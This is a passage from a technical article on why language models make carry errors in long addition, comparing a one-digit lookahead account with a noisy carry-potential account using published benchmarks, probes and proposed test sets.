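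Some scores exceed the supposed bound. In the February preprint, Baeumel and colleagues report that Gemma-7B, given one example, got the hundreds digit right in 96.5% of sums of three numbers and 90.7% of sums of four, compared with published predictions of 92.8% and 87.8%. A model that looks at one column and guesses well could reach both scores.

The preprint also shows that carries are only part of the difficulty. The units digit never receives a carry, so a short lookahead can't affect it directly. Without an example, Mistral got the units digit right in 95% of sums of two numbers, 79% of sums of three and 64% of sums of four. Its accuracy on whole answers fell from 93% to 65% and then 42%. Some of the wrong units digits may result from an earlier wrong digit, but a model that could reliably add a column of four digits would probably do better. The same weakness must also cause some of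 the first-digit errors that the hypothesis would explain as carry errors.

With four numbers of this size, the first digit of the answer is usually the thousands digit, so the next column is the hundreds. Because the numbers run from 100 to 899, their hundreds digits run only from 1 to 8, which further complicates comparing the curves. However, the last digit of the sum of the hundreds digits is still close to evenly distributed, and the corrected formula remains a good approximation.

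### Six-digit sums and three-digit tokens

Three-digit sums can't test Llama-3's lookahead, because the whole answer fits in one token. Baeumel and colleagues therefore had it add six-digit numbers, whose answers take two tokens. The first token ends with the thousands digit. If the model looks one digit past that token, it uses the hundreds digit but not the tens or units.

They again made sets of 100 sums. In the first, no column produces a carry or adds up to 9, as in 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748. In the second, the hundreds send a carry directly to the thousands, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156. In the third, a carry starts in the tens and cascades through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. The accuracy of Llama-3-8B on the thousands digit dropped sharply in the third set, as the hypothesis predicts. Llama-3-70B had its lowest score in the same place:

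| Kind of sum | Hundred-thousands | Ten-thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Carry from the hundreds | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Carry from the tens, through the hundreds | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the one-digit lookahead doesn't depend on model size. The 0.48 stands out, but the first row is a reason for caution. Those sums have no carries, so each digit of the answer is just the sum of two digits, yet the largest model in the study gets each digit wrong a fifth to a third of the time. Something other than carrying must be causing these errors. The model may often not have given its answer in the expected form, which would lower the scores in every column.

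The score for direct carries is also lower than expected. A one-digit lookahead handles these carries correctly, but the thousands digit is right in only 67 of 100 sums, compared with 79 when there is no carry. With sets of this size, the difference could be partly chance.

The six-digit test also has no sums whose hundreds digits add up to 9 with no carry from the tens, which would be the counterpart to 256 + 142. For three-digit sums, comparing the two hard sets showed that information from further right was getting through. Without that comparison, 0.48 could come from guessing the carry at random on all 100 sums. It could equally come from getting the carry right most of the time and getting other sums wrong because of whatever causes the errors in the first row. The drop shows that a cascade across the boundary between two tokens is harder for Llama-3 than a direct carry, but the test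 can't measure how far its lookahead extends.

### How to build such test sets

A reader can run a similar test on any model without looking inside it, but random sums are a poor starting point. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a study of small models trained on addition, instead describes a test set with at least 500 sums for each maximum cascade length. When the carry passed through 20 columns, models that wrote the answer in the usual order got 80% of sums right, while models that wrote it in reverse, starting from the units, stayed close to perfect.

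*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a simple way to create cascades in training data, which is to draw two random numbers and then change some digits of one so that the chosen columns add up to 9. The same method works equally well for tests. Bie and colleagues controlled a related property when they selected long additions with exactly 15 doubtful carries each.

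For a test of lookahead, the sums should come in pairs that differ in a single digit, one with a carry into the digit of interest and one without. In these examples that digit is the thousands, and the first number is always 352,147:

| Columns needed to determine the carry | With a carry | Without a carry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hundreds) | + 214,955 = 567,102 | + 214,755 = 566,902 |
| 2 (hundreds and tens) | + 214,865 = 567,012 | + 214,845 = 566,992 |
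| 3 (hundreds, tens and units) | + 214,855 = 567,002 | + 214,852 = 566,999 |

In the last row, the hundreds digits add up to 9 in both sums, and so do the tens digits, so whether the thousands digit is 7 or 6 depends only on the units digits. To make a full set, the tester keeps this pattern and draws the other digits at random. The digits to the left of the thousands should not produce carries or add up to 9, so that an error there isn't confused with the one under study.

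The tester then adds the two accuracies in each row. If a model uses enough digit columns to determine the carry and makes no other errors, the total is 2. If it has no information beyond the digit columns that add up to 9, the total is 1, even if it prefers one of the two answers. A model with a strict one-digit lookahead would score close to 2 in the first row and close to 1 in the others. A gradual decline from row to row would suggest that the digits further right have some influence but not a dependable one.

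The test should include a set of problems without carries or 9s to measure other kinds of error. Scoring should count the digit of interest separately from the whole answer and set aside answers that begin with words or break off early, which may have lowered Llama-3-70B's scores.

The position of the deciding columns has to suit the tokeniser. For a model with three-digit tokens grouped from the left, the thousands digit of a six-digit answer is a good one to test, because the columns that decide the carry into it all belong to the next token. In a seven-digit answer, the first token would end at the ten-thousands digit instead. For a model that writes one digit at a time, the first digit of the answer is the best one to test, since no earlier error can have affected it.

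With sets of 100 sums, the size Baeumel and colleagues used, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Sets of 500 reduce the margin to about 4 points, which is enough to distinguish a model that gets 60% of the doubtful carries right from one that guesses at random.

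## Testing long additions on commercial models

The lookahead study used models that are small by commercial standards, and most of its sums had only three digits. In a February 2026 study, Bie and colleagues at Google gave widely used commercial models random sums of up to 100 digits. A 100-digit sum has dozens of carries, so even a rare kind of error occurs often enough to study.

Each model added 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 sums in all, and was told to write only the answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested with a tool for executing code. Several other wordings of the question were tried, but none gave significantly better accuracy.

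The grading was lenient. A program removed commas from the response, picked the string of digits closest to the correct sum, and checked whether it matched the sum exactly. If the sum was 1234, the response "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. Odd phrasing therefore explains few of the errors, although "1 234", with a space, counted as wrong.

Bie and colleagues do not state how much hidden reasoning the models were allowed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before they produce a visible answer, and asking for just the answer does not necessarily prevent this, so some of the answers may not be strictly direct.

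Without the code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Bigger models generally did better. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones.

### Sorting the wrong answers

Bie and colleagues checked each wrong answer for three kinds of error in a fixed order and assigned it to the first kind that matched.

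They first looked for runaway answers, which have at least 50% more digits than the correct answer. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, which has six digits, so a nine-digit answer such as 679,011,011 would be a runaway. Some of the runaway answers they found had thousands of digits.

The next check was for misalignment, where the answer looks as if the model had shifted one number sideways before adding. A program appends between one and ten zeros to one of the numbers, computes the new sum, and compares its first six digits with those of the model's answer. In the same example, a zero after the first number gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as misaligned. A zero after the second number gives 1,790,115, so an answer that starts with 179011 also counts. The program tries 20 shifts, and a random answer would match one of them only about 0.002%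 of the time. It compares only six digits because models tend to make further errors after the first. Answers that repeat one of the two numbers are excluded, since a large shift leaves the first digits of the shifted number unchanged in the sum.

The last check was for close carry errors. The program compares the answer with the correct sum from left to right and stops at the first wrong digit. The error is a close carry error in either of two cases:

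- The digit is 1 too high, and the full column sum to its right is 9.
- The digit is 1 too low, and the full column sum to its right is 10.

For 147 + 255 = 402, the answer 302 is a close carry error because its first digit is 1 too low and the tens add up to 10 with the carry from the units. For 256 + 142 = 398, the answer 400 is also a close carry error because the tens add up to 9. For 199 + 199 = 398, the answer 298 is not a close carry error because the tens add up to 19, so the carry is not borderline.

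Close carries differ slightly from the carries that a one-digit lookahead leaves undetermined. In 150 + 250 = 400, the tens digits add up to 10 by themselves, so the lookahead determines the carry, but an answer of 300 would still be a close carry error.

In random sums, the full column sum is 9 or 10 in about 19% of columns. If the first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine incorrect ones, only about 2% of errors would fit this definition. In the actual answers, Bie and colleagues found the two qualifying combinations far more often than any other combination of digit error and column sum.

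The table gives the share of each model's wrong answers that misalignment and close carries explain together.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's were misalignments. A high share in the table therefore doesn't mean a model has trouble with carrying. The percentages are shares of errors, so they also don't measure how often a model is wrong.

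Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers fit only the definition of a close carry error, 8,081 fit only that of a misalignment, and 543 fit both. With so little overlap, the order of the checks hardly affects the results. Close carry errors are harder to notice than misalignments because, in sums of 40 to 80 digits, they usually left only a few digits wrong, while misalignments tended to leave many wrong.

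### Digit grouping

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' digit count was a multiple of three. The difference was clearest for long numbers, where accuracy rose at each multiple of three and fell again at the next length.

The likely cause is that the tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left. A 75-digit number becomes 25 full tokens, split where a person would put the commas. A 76-digit number ends in a one-digit token, and a 77-digit number ends in a two-digit token. That short token changes the place value of every token before it. The second-to-last token represents thousands in a 75-digit number but tens in a 76-digit number, so the model has to account for the length of the last token when it processes the others. Bie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more likely to make mistakes when the numbers contain such short tokens.

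The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also have three-digit tokens, rose and fell with the same period of three. The Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, did not show this pattern. The models most often misaligned the numbers by one whole token, which is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

Single-digit tokens would not necessarily solve the problem. Models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned when all the tokens are the same size.

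Singh and Strouse had found two years earlier that digit grouping affects accuracy. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, each preceded by eight solved examples. They also wrote the same sums with commas, which forced the tokeniser to group the digits from the right. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

The improvement could have come from the familiarity of commas in ordinary text or from the extra tokens they add. Singh and Strouse ruled out both explanations in further tests on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well as commas. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged did not help.

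Most of the errors came from sums whose answer had one more digit than either number. In these sums, the tokens of the answer don't line up with those of the question, as in the earlier example of 8,302,080 + 3,529,456. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of them right. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which starts the answer's second token, was wrong. The fourth digit was often off by more than 1, so missed carries can't be the main explanation.

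But that mismatch can't explain GPT-5's pattern by itself. When two long random numbers have the same number of digits, their sum has an extra digit about 60% of the time, which shifts the answer's tokens relative to the question's whether or not the numbers' length is a multiple of three. The short token at the end of each number is a better explanation for GPT-5, though both effects come from grouping digits from the left.

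In Singh and Strouse's tests with commas, GPT-3.5 still got 25 of 1,300 sums wrong, and 24 of the wrong answers had a digit that was 1 too high or too low. That digit was always the last in its token, the one that depends on a carry from the next token. The total number of carries in a sum had no clear effect on accuracy. Both findings are consistent with a model that handles carries well within a token but sometimes makes mistakes with carries between tokens.

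The effect of grouping also varied between versions of GPT-4, so a result for one version may not hold for the next. The effect was weaker in the June 2023 version than in the March version, then stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Independent errors at close carries

A long sum gives a model many chances to get a close carry wrong. Bie and colleagues propose a simple description of these errors, using a formula they credit to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Suppose that a sum has n close carries, and that the model gets each one wrong with the same probability p, whatever happened at the others. If it makes no other kind of error, the probability of a correct answer is

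(1 − p)ⁿ.

About one column in five has a close carry, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15 close carries. If p is 0.02, the model gets each close carry right 98% of the time, and the whole answer right with probability 0.98¹⁵, or about 74%. The table gives this probability for other lengths and error rates. All the values of p are hypothetical.

| Digits in each number | Close carries, roughly | p = 0.01 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 |
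|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 25 | 5 | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 50 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 60% |
| 75 | 15 | 86% | 74% | 46% |
| 100 | 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |

A model that gets almost every short sum right can fail on a third of long ones without getting any worse at individual carries.

To test the description, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. For each model, they chose the error probability per close carry, p, that gave the observed error rate. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If the errors are independent, the probability of exactly i correct carries before the first mistake is p(1 − p)ⁱ.

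The counts often came close to this prediction, and Gemma 3 27B fit it best. Several other models were less likely than predicted to make their first mistake at the last close carry. Bie and colleagues connect this with a general rise in accuracy for the lowest digits. This may be because the last close carry has fewer columns to its right, which leaves less to work out.

The test checks only the position of the first mistake, because fitting p to the observed error rate guaranteed that the formula would give the right overall accuracy on these sums. With a p of 0.02, the predicted positions are also nearly uniform, with about 7.7% of the wrong answers having their first error at the first close carry and 5.8% at the fifteenth. The match therefore mainly shows that mistakes are spread fairly evenly along the number. Every selected sum had the same n, so the test can't show whether p stays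 the same when the numbers get longer.

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also does not predict a model's accuracy on ordinary sums, because it leaves out misalignments and all other errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly made misalignment errors, so the formula covers only a minority of their errors.

Even so, evenly spread mistakes don't fit a fixed rule that always drops certain carries. These models usually get close carries right but can miss any of them.

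With the code tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show the steep decline with length. It usually computed the sum with a short Python script. The remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the tool's result incorrectly.

### Later models

Newer versions have replaced all the commercial models in this test. No published test of direct addition appears to cover the GPT-6 models, the Claude 5 series or Gemini 4, which are current in December 2026.

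The closest evidence on current commercial models comes from tests of their immediate predecessors. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of number problem, including arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between formats. Ni ran Gemini 3 with hidden reasoning set to minimal and to high. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

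| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Accuracy fell sharply on longer numbers except when Gemini reasoned at length, which took about 6,000 extra tokens per question. These scores combine many tasks, some much harder than addition, so they don't show how well any model adds. Even on the minimal reasoning setting, Gemini was probably writing out some of its working instead of answering directly. Its visible responses averaged 169 tokens on that setting and 38 on the high one.

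For addition alone, the closest repeat of the Google test used models that anyone can download. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave several of these models 100 random addition problems at each length and asked for only the sum. They turned off hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B got 26% right at 35 digits and 13% at 50.

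These two scores allow a rough check of whether errors accumulate at a steady rate. If each extra digit adds the same risk, accuracy at 50 digits should be 0.26 raised to the power 50/35, or about 15%. The observed 13% is well within the margin of error for 100 sums. But any error that is equally likely in every column would produce the same decline, so the check doesn't show that close carries are the cause.

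Smaller models fail on much shorter numbers. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-1.5B got at most 2% of sums right at every length from 17 to 30 digits. A version with 0.5 billion parameters did equally badly from nine digits on. An AI agent then wrote an addition procedure directly into the models' weights. In all ten official sessions, the altered model got every test sum right at lengths from 1 to 30 digits, although the agent could run it only on numbers of up to 12 digits while building the procedure. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same practice material still became less accurate on longer numbers.

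The altered models, like the hand-set networks in Papailiopoulos's contest, suggest that reliable addition without tools may not require a new model design. Bie and colleagues conclude that it will require new designs, data and training strategies.

Multiplication tests suggest progress. *Even GPT-5.2 Can’t Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 miscalculated 127 × 82 in January 2026. By June, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 had got all 35 answers right in *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check by sanand0 (2025) that includes a product of two nine-digit numbers. However, the models in that check could write out their working instead of answering directly.

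### Addition and research mathematics

Systems of the same kind now solve some problems that mathematicians had not. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures, proving one and finding a counterexample to the other. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

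The models did addition and tried to prove conjectures under very different conditions, though addition is far easier for a person. Each attempt at a conjecture could take up to 72 hours and had a nominal budget of $300, and the FrontierMath scores come from models on their maximum reasoning setting. A model with single-digit tokens that answers a 75-digit sum directly runs its network once per digit and has nowhere to write down a carry.

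Tools widen the gap further. *The Endless Exam* (2026) asks models to construct mathematical objects. Access to code and the web raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 69.81 to 180.06, and raised the number of problems for which it produced valid constructions from 57 to all 69.

Errors in direct addition show that a number in a model's answer can be wrong even when the surrounding mathematics is sophisticated, particularly if the model produced the number without writing out the steps or using a tool. They are no reason to doubt a proof that a model has worked out at length and others have checked. They also don't show that the model lacks a correct procedure for addition, because it may be able to carry one out in writing.

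The newer models' success in mathematics also does not show that they have become reliable at direct addition. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares progress with and without written-out reasoning, or chain of thought. It attributes most of the capability gains since GPT-4 to such reasoning, and less to what models can work out in a single run of the network. Direct addition depends on the single run, so only a new test of long sums would show how much current models have improved at it.

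## Telling a short lookahead from a noisy carry estimate

The one-digit lookahead explanation attributes carry errors to the model ignoring every column beyond the next lower one. Wen and colleagues propose instead that the model uses all the lower columns but adds them up imprecisely. It estimates how close they come to producing a carry, and writes a wrong digit when a small error pushes the estimate past a whole number. Both explanations predict off-by-one errors in columns that are close to carrying, so most of the evidence so far fits either one. But they predict different results for some sums, which are easy to construct.

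### The carry potential

The quantity that the model supposedly estimates is the carry potential, the value of all the lower columns written as a decimal number. If sᵢ is the raw sum of column i, the potential for that column is

Φᵢ = sᵢ₋₁/10 + sᵢ₋₂/100 + sᵢ₋₃/1000 + …

and its whole part is the true incoming carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. A quicker way to get the same number is to cut off the hundreds digits, add what remains, and divide by 100: (23 + 92 + 36)/100 = 1.51.

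Wen and colleagues suppose that the model works with Φ plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and then rounds down. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of a wrong carry is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers missed carries, where the estimate falls below the whole number it should have reached. The second covers false carries, where the estimate reaches the next whole number. For σ = 0.05, the value they found for one model, the formula gives these error rates:

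| Distance from Φ to the nearest whole number | Predicted error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 42% |
| 0.02 | 34% |
| 0.05 | 16% |
| 0.10 | 2.3% |
| 0.15 | 0.1% |

The noise stands for differences between sums that the formula leaves out. Two sums with the same potential can still come out differently because their digits differ. The name "noise" is slightly misleading because the model always wrote its most probable token, so it would give the same answer each time it got the same sum.

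The formula is also unreliable at the ends of its range. In 199 + 199, the potential for the hundreds is 1.98, so the formula predicts that a model will often carry 2, which is impossible when adding two numbers. A model may well have learned that limit, so such sums make poor tests.

### The error curve of Qwen3-4B

To test the formula, Wen and colleagues gave Alibaba's Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so that no error could result from an earlier one, and plotted the rate of off-by-one errors against the carry potential. Errors peaked near 1 and 2 and were rarest near the halfway points. With a noise level of about 0.05, the formula fit the curve with an R² of 0.80 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average error rate).

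Qwen3-8B on twelve-digit numbers and Gemma-3-4B-IT on ten-digit numbers produced similar curves, with noise of about 0.05 and 0.07 and an R² of roughly 0.7. For Qwen3-4B, the fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the pattern.

The peaks are weaker evidence than they look, because a one-digit lookahead can also produce them. When three numbers are added, the next column does not settle the carry if its raw sum ends in 8 or 9. The sensible guess is no extra carry after an 8, which needs an incoming 2 to produce one, and an extra carry after a 9, which needs only a 1. With a raw sum of 9, this guess is wrong only if nothing carries in from further right, which puts the potential between 0.9 and 1. With a raw sum of 8, it is wrong only if the potential is between 1 and 1.1. In both cases, the errors fall close to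 a whole number.

The next table compares the two curves. The lookahead figures are a calculation for long random numbers, not a result from the paper.

| Carry potential | Noisy estimate, σ = 0.05 | One-digit lookahead with the likelier guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 5% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.98 | 34% | 37% |
| 1.02 | 34% | 28% |
| 1.05 | 16% | 10% |
| 1.08 | 5% | 2% |

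A curve with an R² of 0.80 can't distinguish these columns. A lookahead that guesses by coin toss would produce a wider peak, with an error rate of about 28% at 0.90, but the scores on the carry sets are already evidence against blind guessing. To distinguish a noisy estimate from a sensible lookahead, Wen and colleagues would have to plot a separate curve for each raw sum of the next column, but their published curve pools all the sums.

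The fitted formula also predicts too few errors. Averaged over all potentials, noise of 0.05 gives a wrong digit about 4% of the time, but Qwen3-4B got nearly 14% of digits wrong in another experiment on sums of the same kind. The formula seems to describe where the errors fall better than how many there are.

### Reading the carry from the activations

If the model estimates a continuous potential, the estimate should be readable in its activations. Wen and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of Qwen3-4B at the point where it was about to write the fifth digit of the answer:

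| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digit the model was about to write | 98.81% |
| Raw column sum, last digit only | 98.60% |
| Incoming carry | 96.84% |
| Correct digit | 94.85% |
| Carry potential, rounded down | 92.08% |
| Whether the model's digit was correct | 82.41% |

The raw column sum is easy to read, and a further probe helps show that this holds when the model is wrong. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the probe identified the full column sum, out of 28 possible values, 89.35% of the time. An off-by-one digit could come from a wrong column sum or a wrong carry. Wen and colleagues assume that the column sum is usually right, and the probe result supports this assumption for most errors.

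Probes can also read the carry potential, but less accurately than the carry itself. This counts slightly against a theory in which the model derives the carry from the potential. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of turning a position on a continuous scale into a whole number. The comparison is also not quite fair, because they trained the potential probe to minimise numerical error, not to predict the correct side of a threshold.

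They also mapped the activations in two dimensions and found a cluster for each written digit, divided into groups by incoming carry. Off-by-one errors lay mostly in the gaps between clusters. Among the small arithmetic-only models of Quirke and colleagues, a partly trained one had the same bridges between clusters and the same peaks in its error curve, while a fully trained one had more isolated clusters. A continuous estimate may therefore be a stage that can end with further training.

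### Pushing the activations toward a carry

In the steering test, Wen and colleagues took columns whose raw sum ends in 3, where the correct digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They averaged these activations over the correct answers of each kind, then moved individual activations along the line between the two averages until the written digit changed.

| Carry potential | Correct digit | Digit written | Push needed to change it |
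|---|---|---|---|
| 1.62 | 4 | 4 | about +0.5 |
| 1.96 | 4 | 5 | about −0.1 |
| 2.00 | 5 | 4 | about +0.3 |
| 2.36 | 5 | 5 | about −0.5 |

The two wrong answers have potentials next to 2 and needed a smaller push than the two correct ones, as the noisy account predicts. But these are four chosen examples, and the direction of the push is the difference between activations that lead to a 4 and activations that lead to a 5. In the last layer, such a push should favour the 5 whatever the network did to get there. The test shows that the choice between neighbouring digits is a matter of degree, but not that it depends on the carry potential, since a model guessing with low confidence would also be easy to push.

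### Correcting digits with two probes

Wen and colleagues then used two probes to correct the model's digits as it wrote them. One probe reads the last digit of the raw column sum, and the other estimates the carry potential. The method adds the two values and replaces the model's digit if it doesn't match the result.

Suppose the column-sum probe gives 3, the potential probe gives 1.96, and the model is about to write 5. Rounding 1.96 down gives a carry of 1, so the digit should be 4, and the strict version of the method changes the 5 to a 4. A more cautious version allows for an error of 0.1 in the potential. The true value could then be between 1.86 and 2.06, so the carry could be 1 or 2, and this version keeps the 5.

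| Method, on Qwen3-4B | Digits correct | Wrong digits corrected | Correct digits left alone | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.26% | – | – | 28.1% |
| Two probes, strict | 87.27% | 44.39% | 94.07% | 23.2% |
| Two probes, tolerance 0.1 | 89.56% | 30.46% | 98.13% | 32.4% |
| One probe trained on the correct digit | 89.13% | 31.73% | 97.65% | 30.0% |

The strict version corrects more wrong digits but also changes so many correct ones that fewer whole answers come out right. With the tolerance, digit accuracy rises from 86.26% to 89.56%, though two in three answers are still wrong. A single probe that predicts the correct digit directly does almost as well here and does better on Qwen3-8B, where it raised the share of correct answers from 56.3% to 64.4%. The two probes with the tolerance raised it to 57.1%. The method therefore has no clear advantage as a way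 to repair answers, but it is of interest for what it reveals about the errors.

To find out which of the two quantities was the weak point, Wen and colleagues replaced each probe's reading with the true value in turn, using the strict version:

| Column sum | Carry | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
| from the probe | from the probe | 86.7% |
| true value | from the probe | 90.5% |
| from the probe | true value | 96.0% |

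Supplying the true carry helps much more than supplying the true column sum, and 657 of 705 errors at the fifth digit were off by one. These results suggest that the carry is the main source of error. They don't distinguish a short lookahead from a noisy carry estimate, however, since both would get the column sum right and the carry wrong.

The probes corrected 30% to 44% of the wrong digits, which is hard to explain with the simplest version of the noisy-estimate account. If the network had only one estimate of the carry and noise corrupted it, a probe reading that estimate would make the same mistake as the model. The activations must therefore sometimes contain better information about the carry than the model uses.

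### Sums on which the explanations disagree

The two explanations are easiest to tell apart on sums that are easy under one and hard under the other. In 149 + 249 = 398, the tens digits add up to 8, so a one-digit lookahead correctly gives no carry and a first digit of 3. Under the noisy carry estimate, the potential is 0.8 + 0.18 = 0.98, and with noise of 0.05 the error formula predicts that the model will start with 4 about 34% of the time.

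In 150 + 140 = 290, the tens digits add up to 9, so the coin-toss version of the lookahead predicts a wrong first digit half the time. The potential is 0.90, far enough below 1 that the noisy account predicts an error rate of only about 2%.

Other combinations fill in the picture:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Errors, coin-toss lookahead | Errors, noisy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
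| 140 + 240 = 380 | 8 | 0.80 | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |
| 150 + 140 = 290 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 154 + 145 = 299 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
| 159 + 149 = 308 | 9 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |
| 151 + 151 = 302 | 10 | 1.02 | 0% | 34% |
| 159 + 159 = 318 | 10 | 1.18 | 0% | under 0.1% |

The percentages in the last column are only illustrative. They use the noise level for sums of three ten-digit numbers, because Wen and colleagues didn't fit one for sums of two. The noise grew with each number added, so it is probably lower for two. At a noise level of 0.02, the predicted error rate would be 16% for 149 + 249 and practically zero for 150 + 140. The noisy account predicts more errors on 149 + 249 than on 150 + 140 at any noise level.

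In an example from Wen and colleagues, the model was asked for 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 and wrote 1,315,289,000,060 instead of 1,315,288,899,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions, where it wrote 9 instead of 8. The digits in the next column to the right, 6, 0 and 1, add up to 7. That column can receive a carry of at most 2, so a one-digit lookahead would have ruled out the extra carry into the millions. The potential was 0.899, for which the fitted formula gives an error rate of about 2%. One such error in thousands of sums is weak evidence against the lookahead, but frequent errors of this kind would be hard to reconcile with it.

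The noisy account fits two models' scores surprisingly well on the carry sets that Baeumel and colleagues built for three-digit sums. With random units digits and noise of 0.05, the error formula predicts 68% accuracy on the cascade set and 76% on the set where the tens add up to 9 without a carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. In the preprint, the older Gemma-7B scored 81% and 86%, and noise of 0.02 would give 81% and 90%. The formula fits Gemma-2-9B less well because that model scored higher on the cascade set than on the other. Matching its scores would require an estimate that tends to be too high as well as noisy.

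This agreement still doesn't test the point in dispute. Baeumel and colleagues did not separate tens sums of 8 and 10 from the safer ones, and these sums make up only about a fifth of the sets that a lookahead should get right. The noisy account therefore predicts two or three errors per 100 sums in those sets, too few to notice.

### Splitting close carry errors by column sum

Long sums may already be enough to tell a short lookahead from a noisy carry estimate. Bie and colleagues define close carry errors by the full column sum, which includes the incoming carry. A full sum of 9 can be a raw 9 without an incoming carry or a raw 8 with one, and a full sum of 10 can be a raw 10 without one or a raw 9 with one. In long random sums, about 47% of close carries come from columns with a raw sum of 8 or 10, where a one-digit lookahead gets the outgoing carry right.

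Their published counts do not separate these cases, so the thousands of close carry errors they found do not favor either explanation. Splitting the errors by raw column sum would help distinguish the two. Under a strict one-digit lookahead, none should occur next to a raw sum of 8 or 10. Under the noisy account, about 27% should occur there if the noise is 0.05, and about 11% if it is 0.02.

Some errors there might have other causes, so the split needs a comparison group. When a column's raw sum is 8, the lookahead account predicts the same low error rate with or without an incoming carry. The noisy account predicts more errors with an incoming carry, because the potential is then closer to 1. Models that write one digit at a time would give the clearest result.

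A new test could vary the distance from the threshold while keeping the raw sum of the next column fixed. If that sum is always 9, a lookahead that guesses the carry, either at random or with a fixed default, should be equally accurate however large the digits further right are, as long as the true carry stays the same. A noisy estimate should become steadily more accurate as the potential moves away from 1. The test would also detect a model that computes some carries exactly and guesses the rest, whose error rate should also be flat.

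Longer numbers make the test more sensitive. In 1499 + 2499 = 3998, the hundreds digits still sum to 8, but the potential for the thousands is 0.998. With noise of only 0.01, the formula predicts errors on about 42% of such sums, while a one-digit lookahead predicts none. These numbers are unusual, so a tester should vary the leading digits and check that strings of 9s don't cause errors for some other reason.

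By contrast, the paired six-digit sums given earlier as a test of lookahead would not distinguish a short lookahead from a noisy estimate, because a noisy estimate with σ = 0.05 should produce combined accuracies of 1.95, 1.16 and 1.02, barely different from the 2, 1 and 1 of a strict lookahead.

### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

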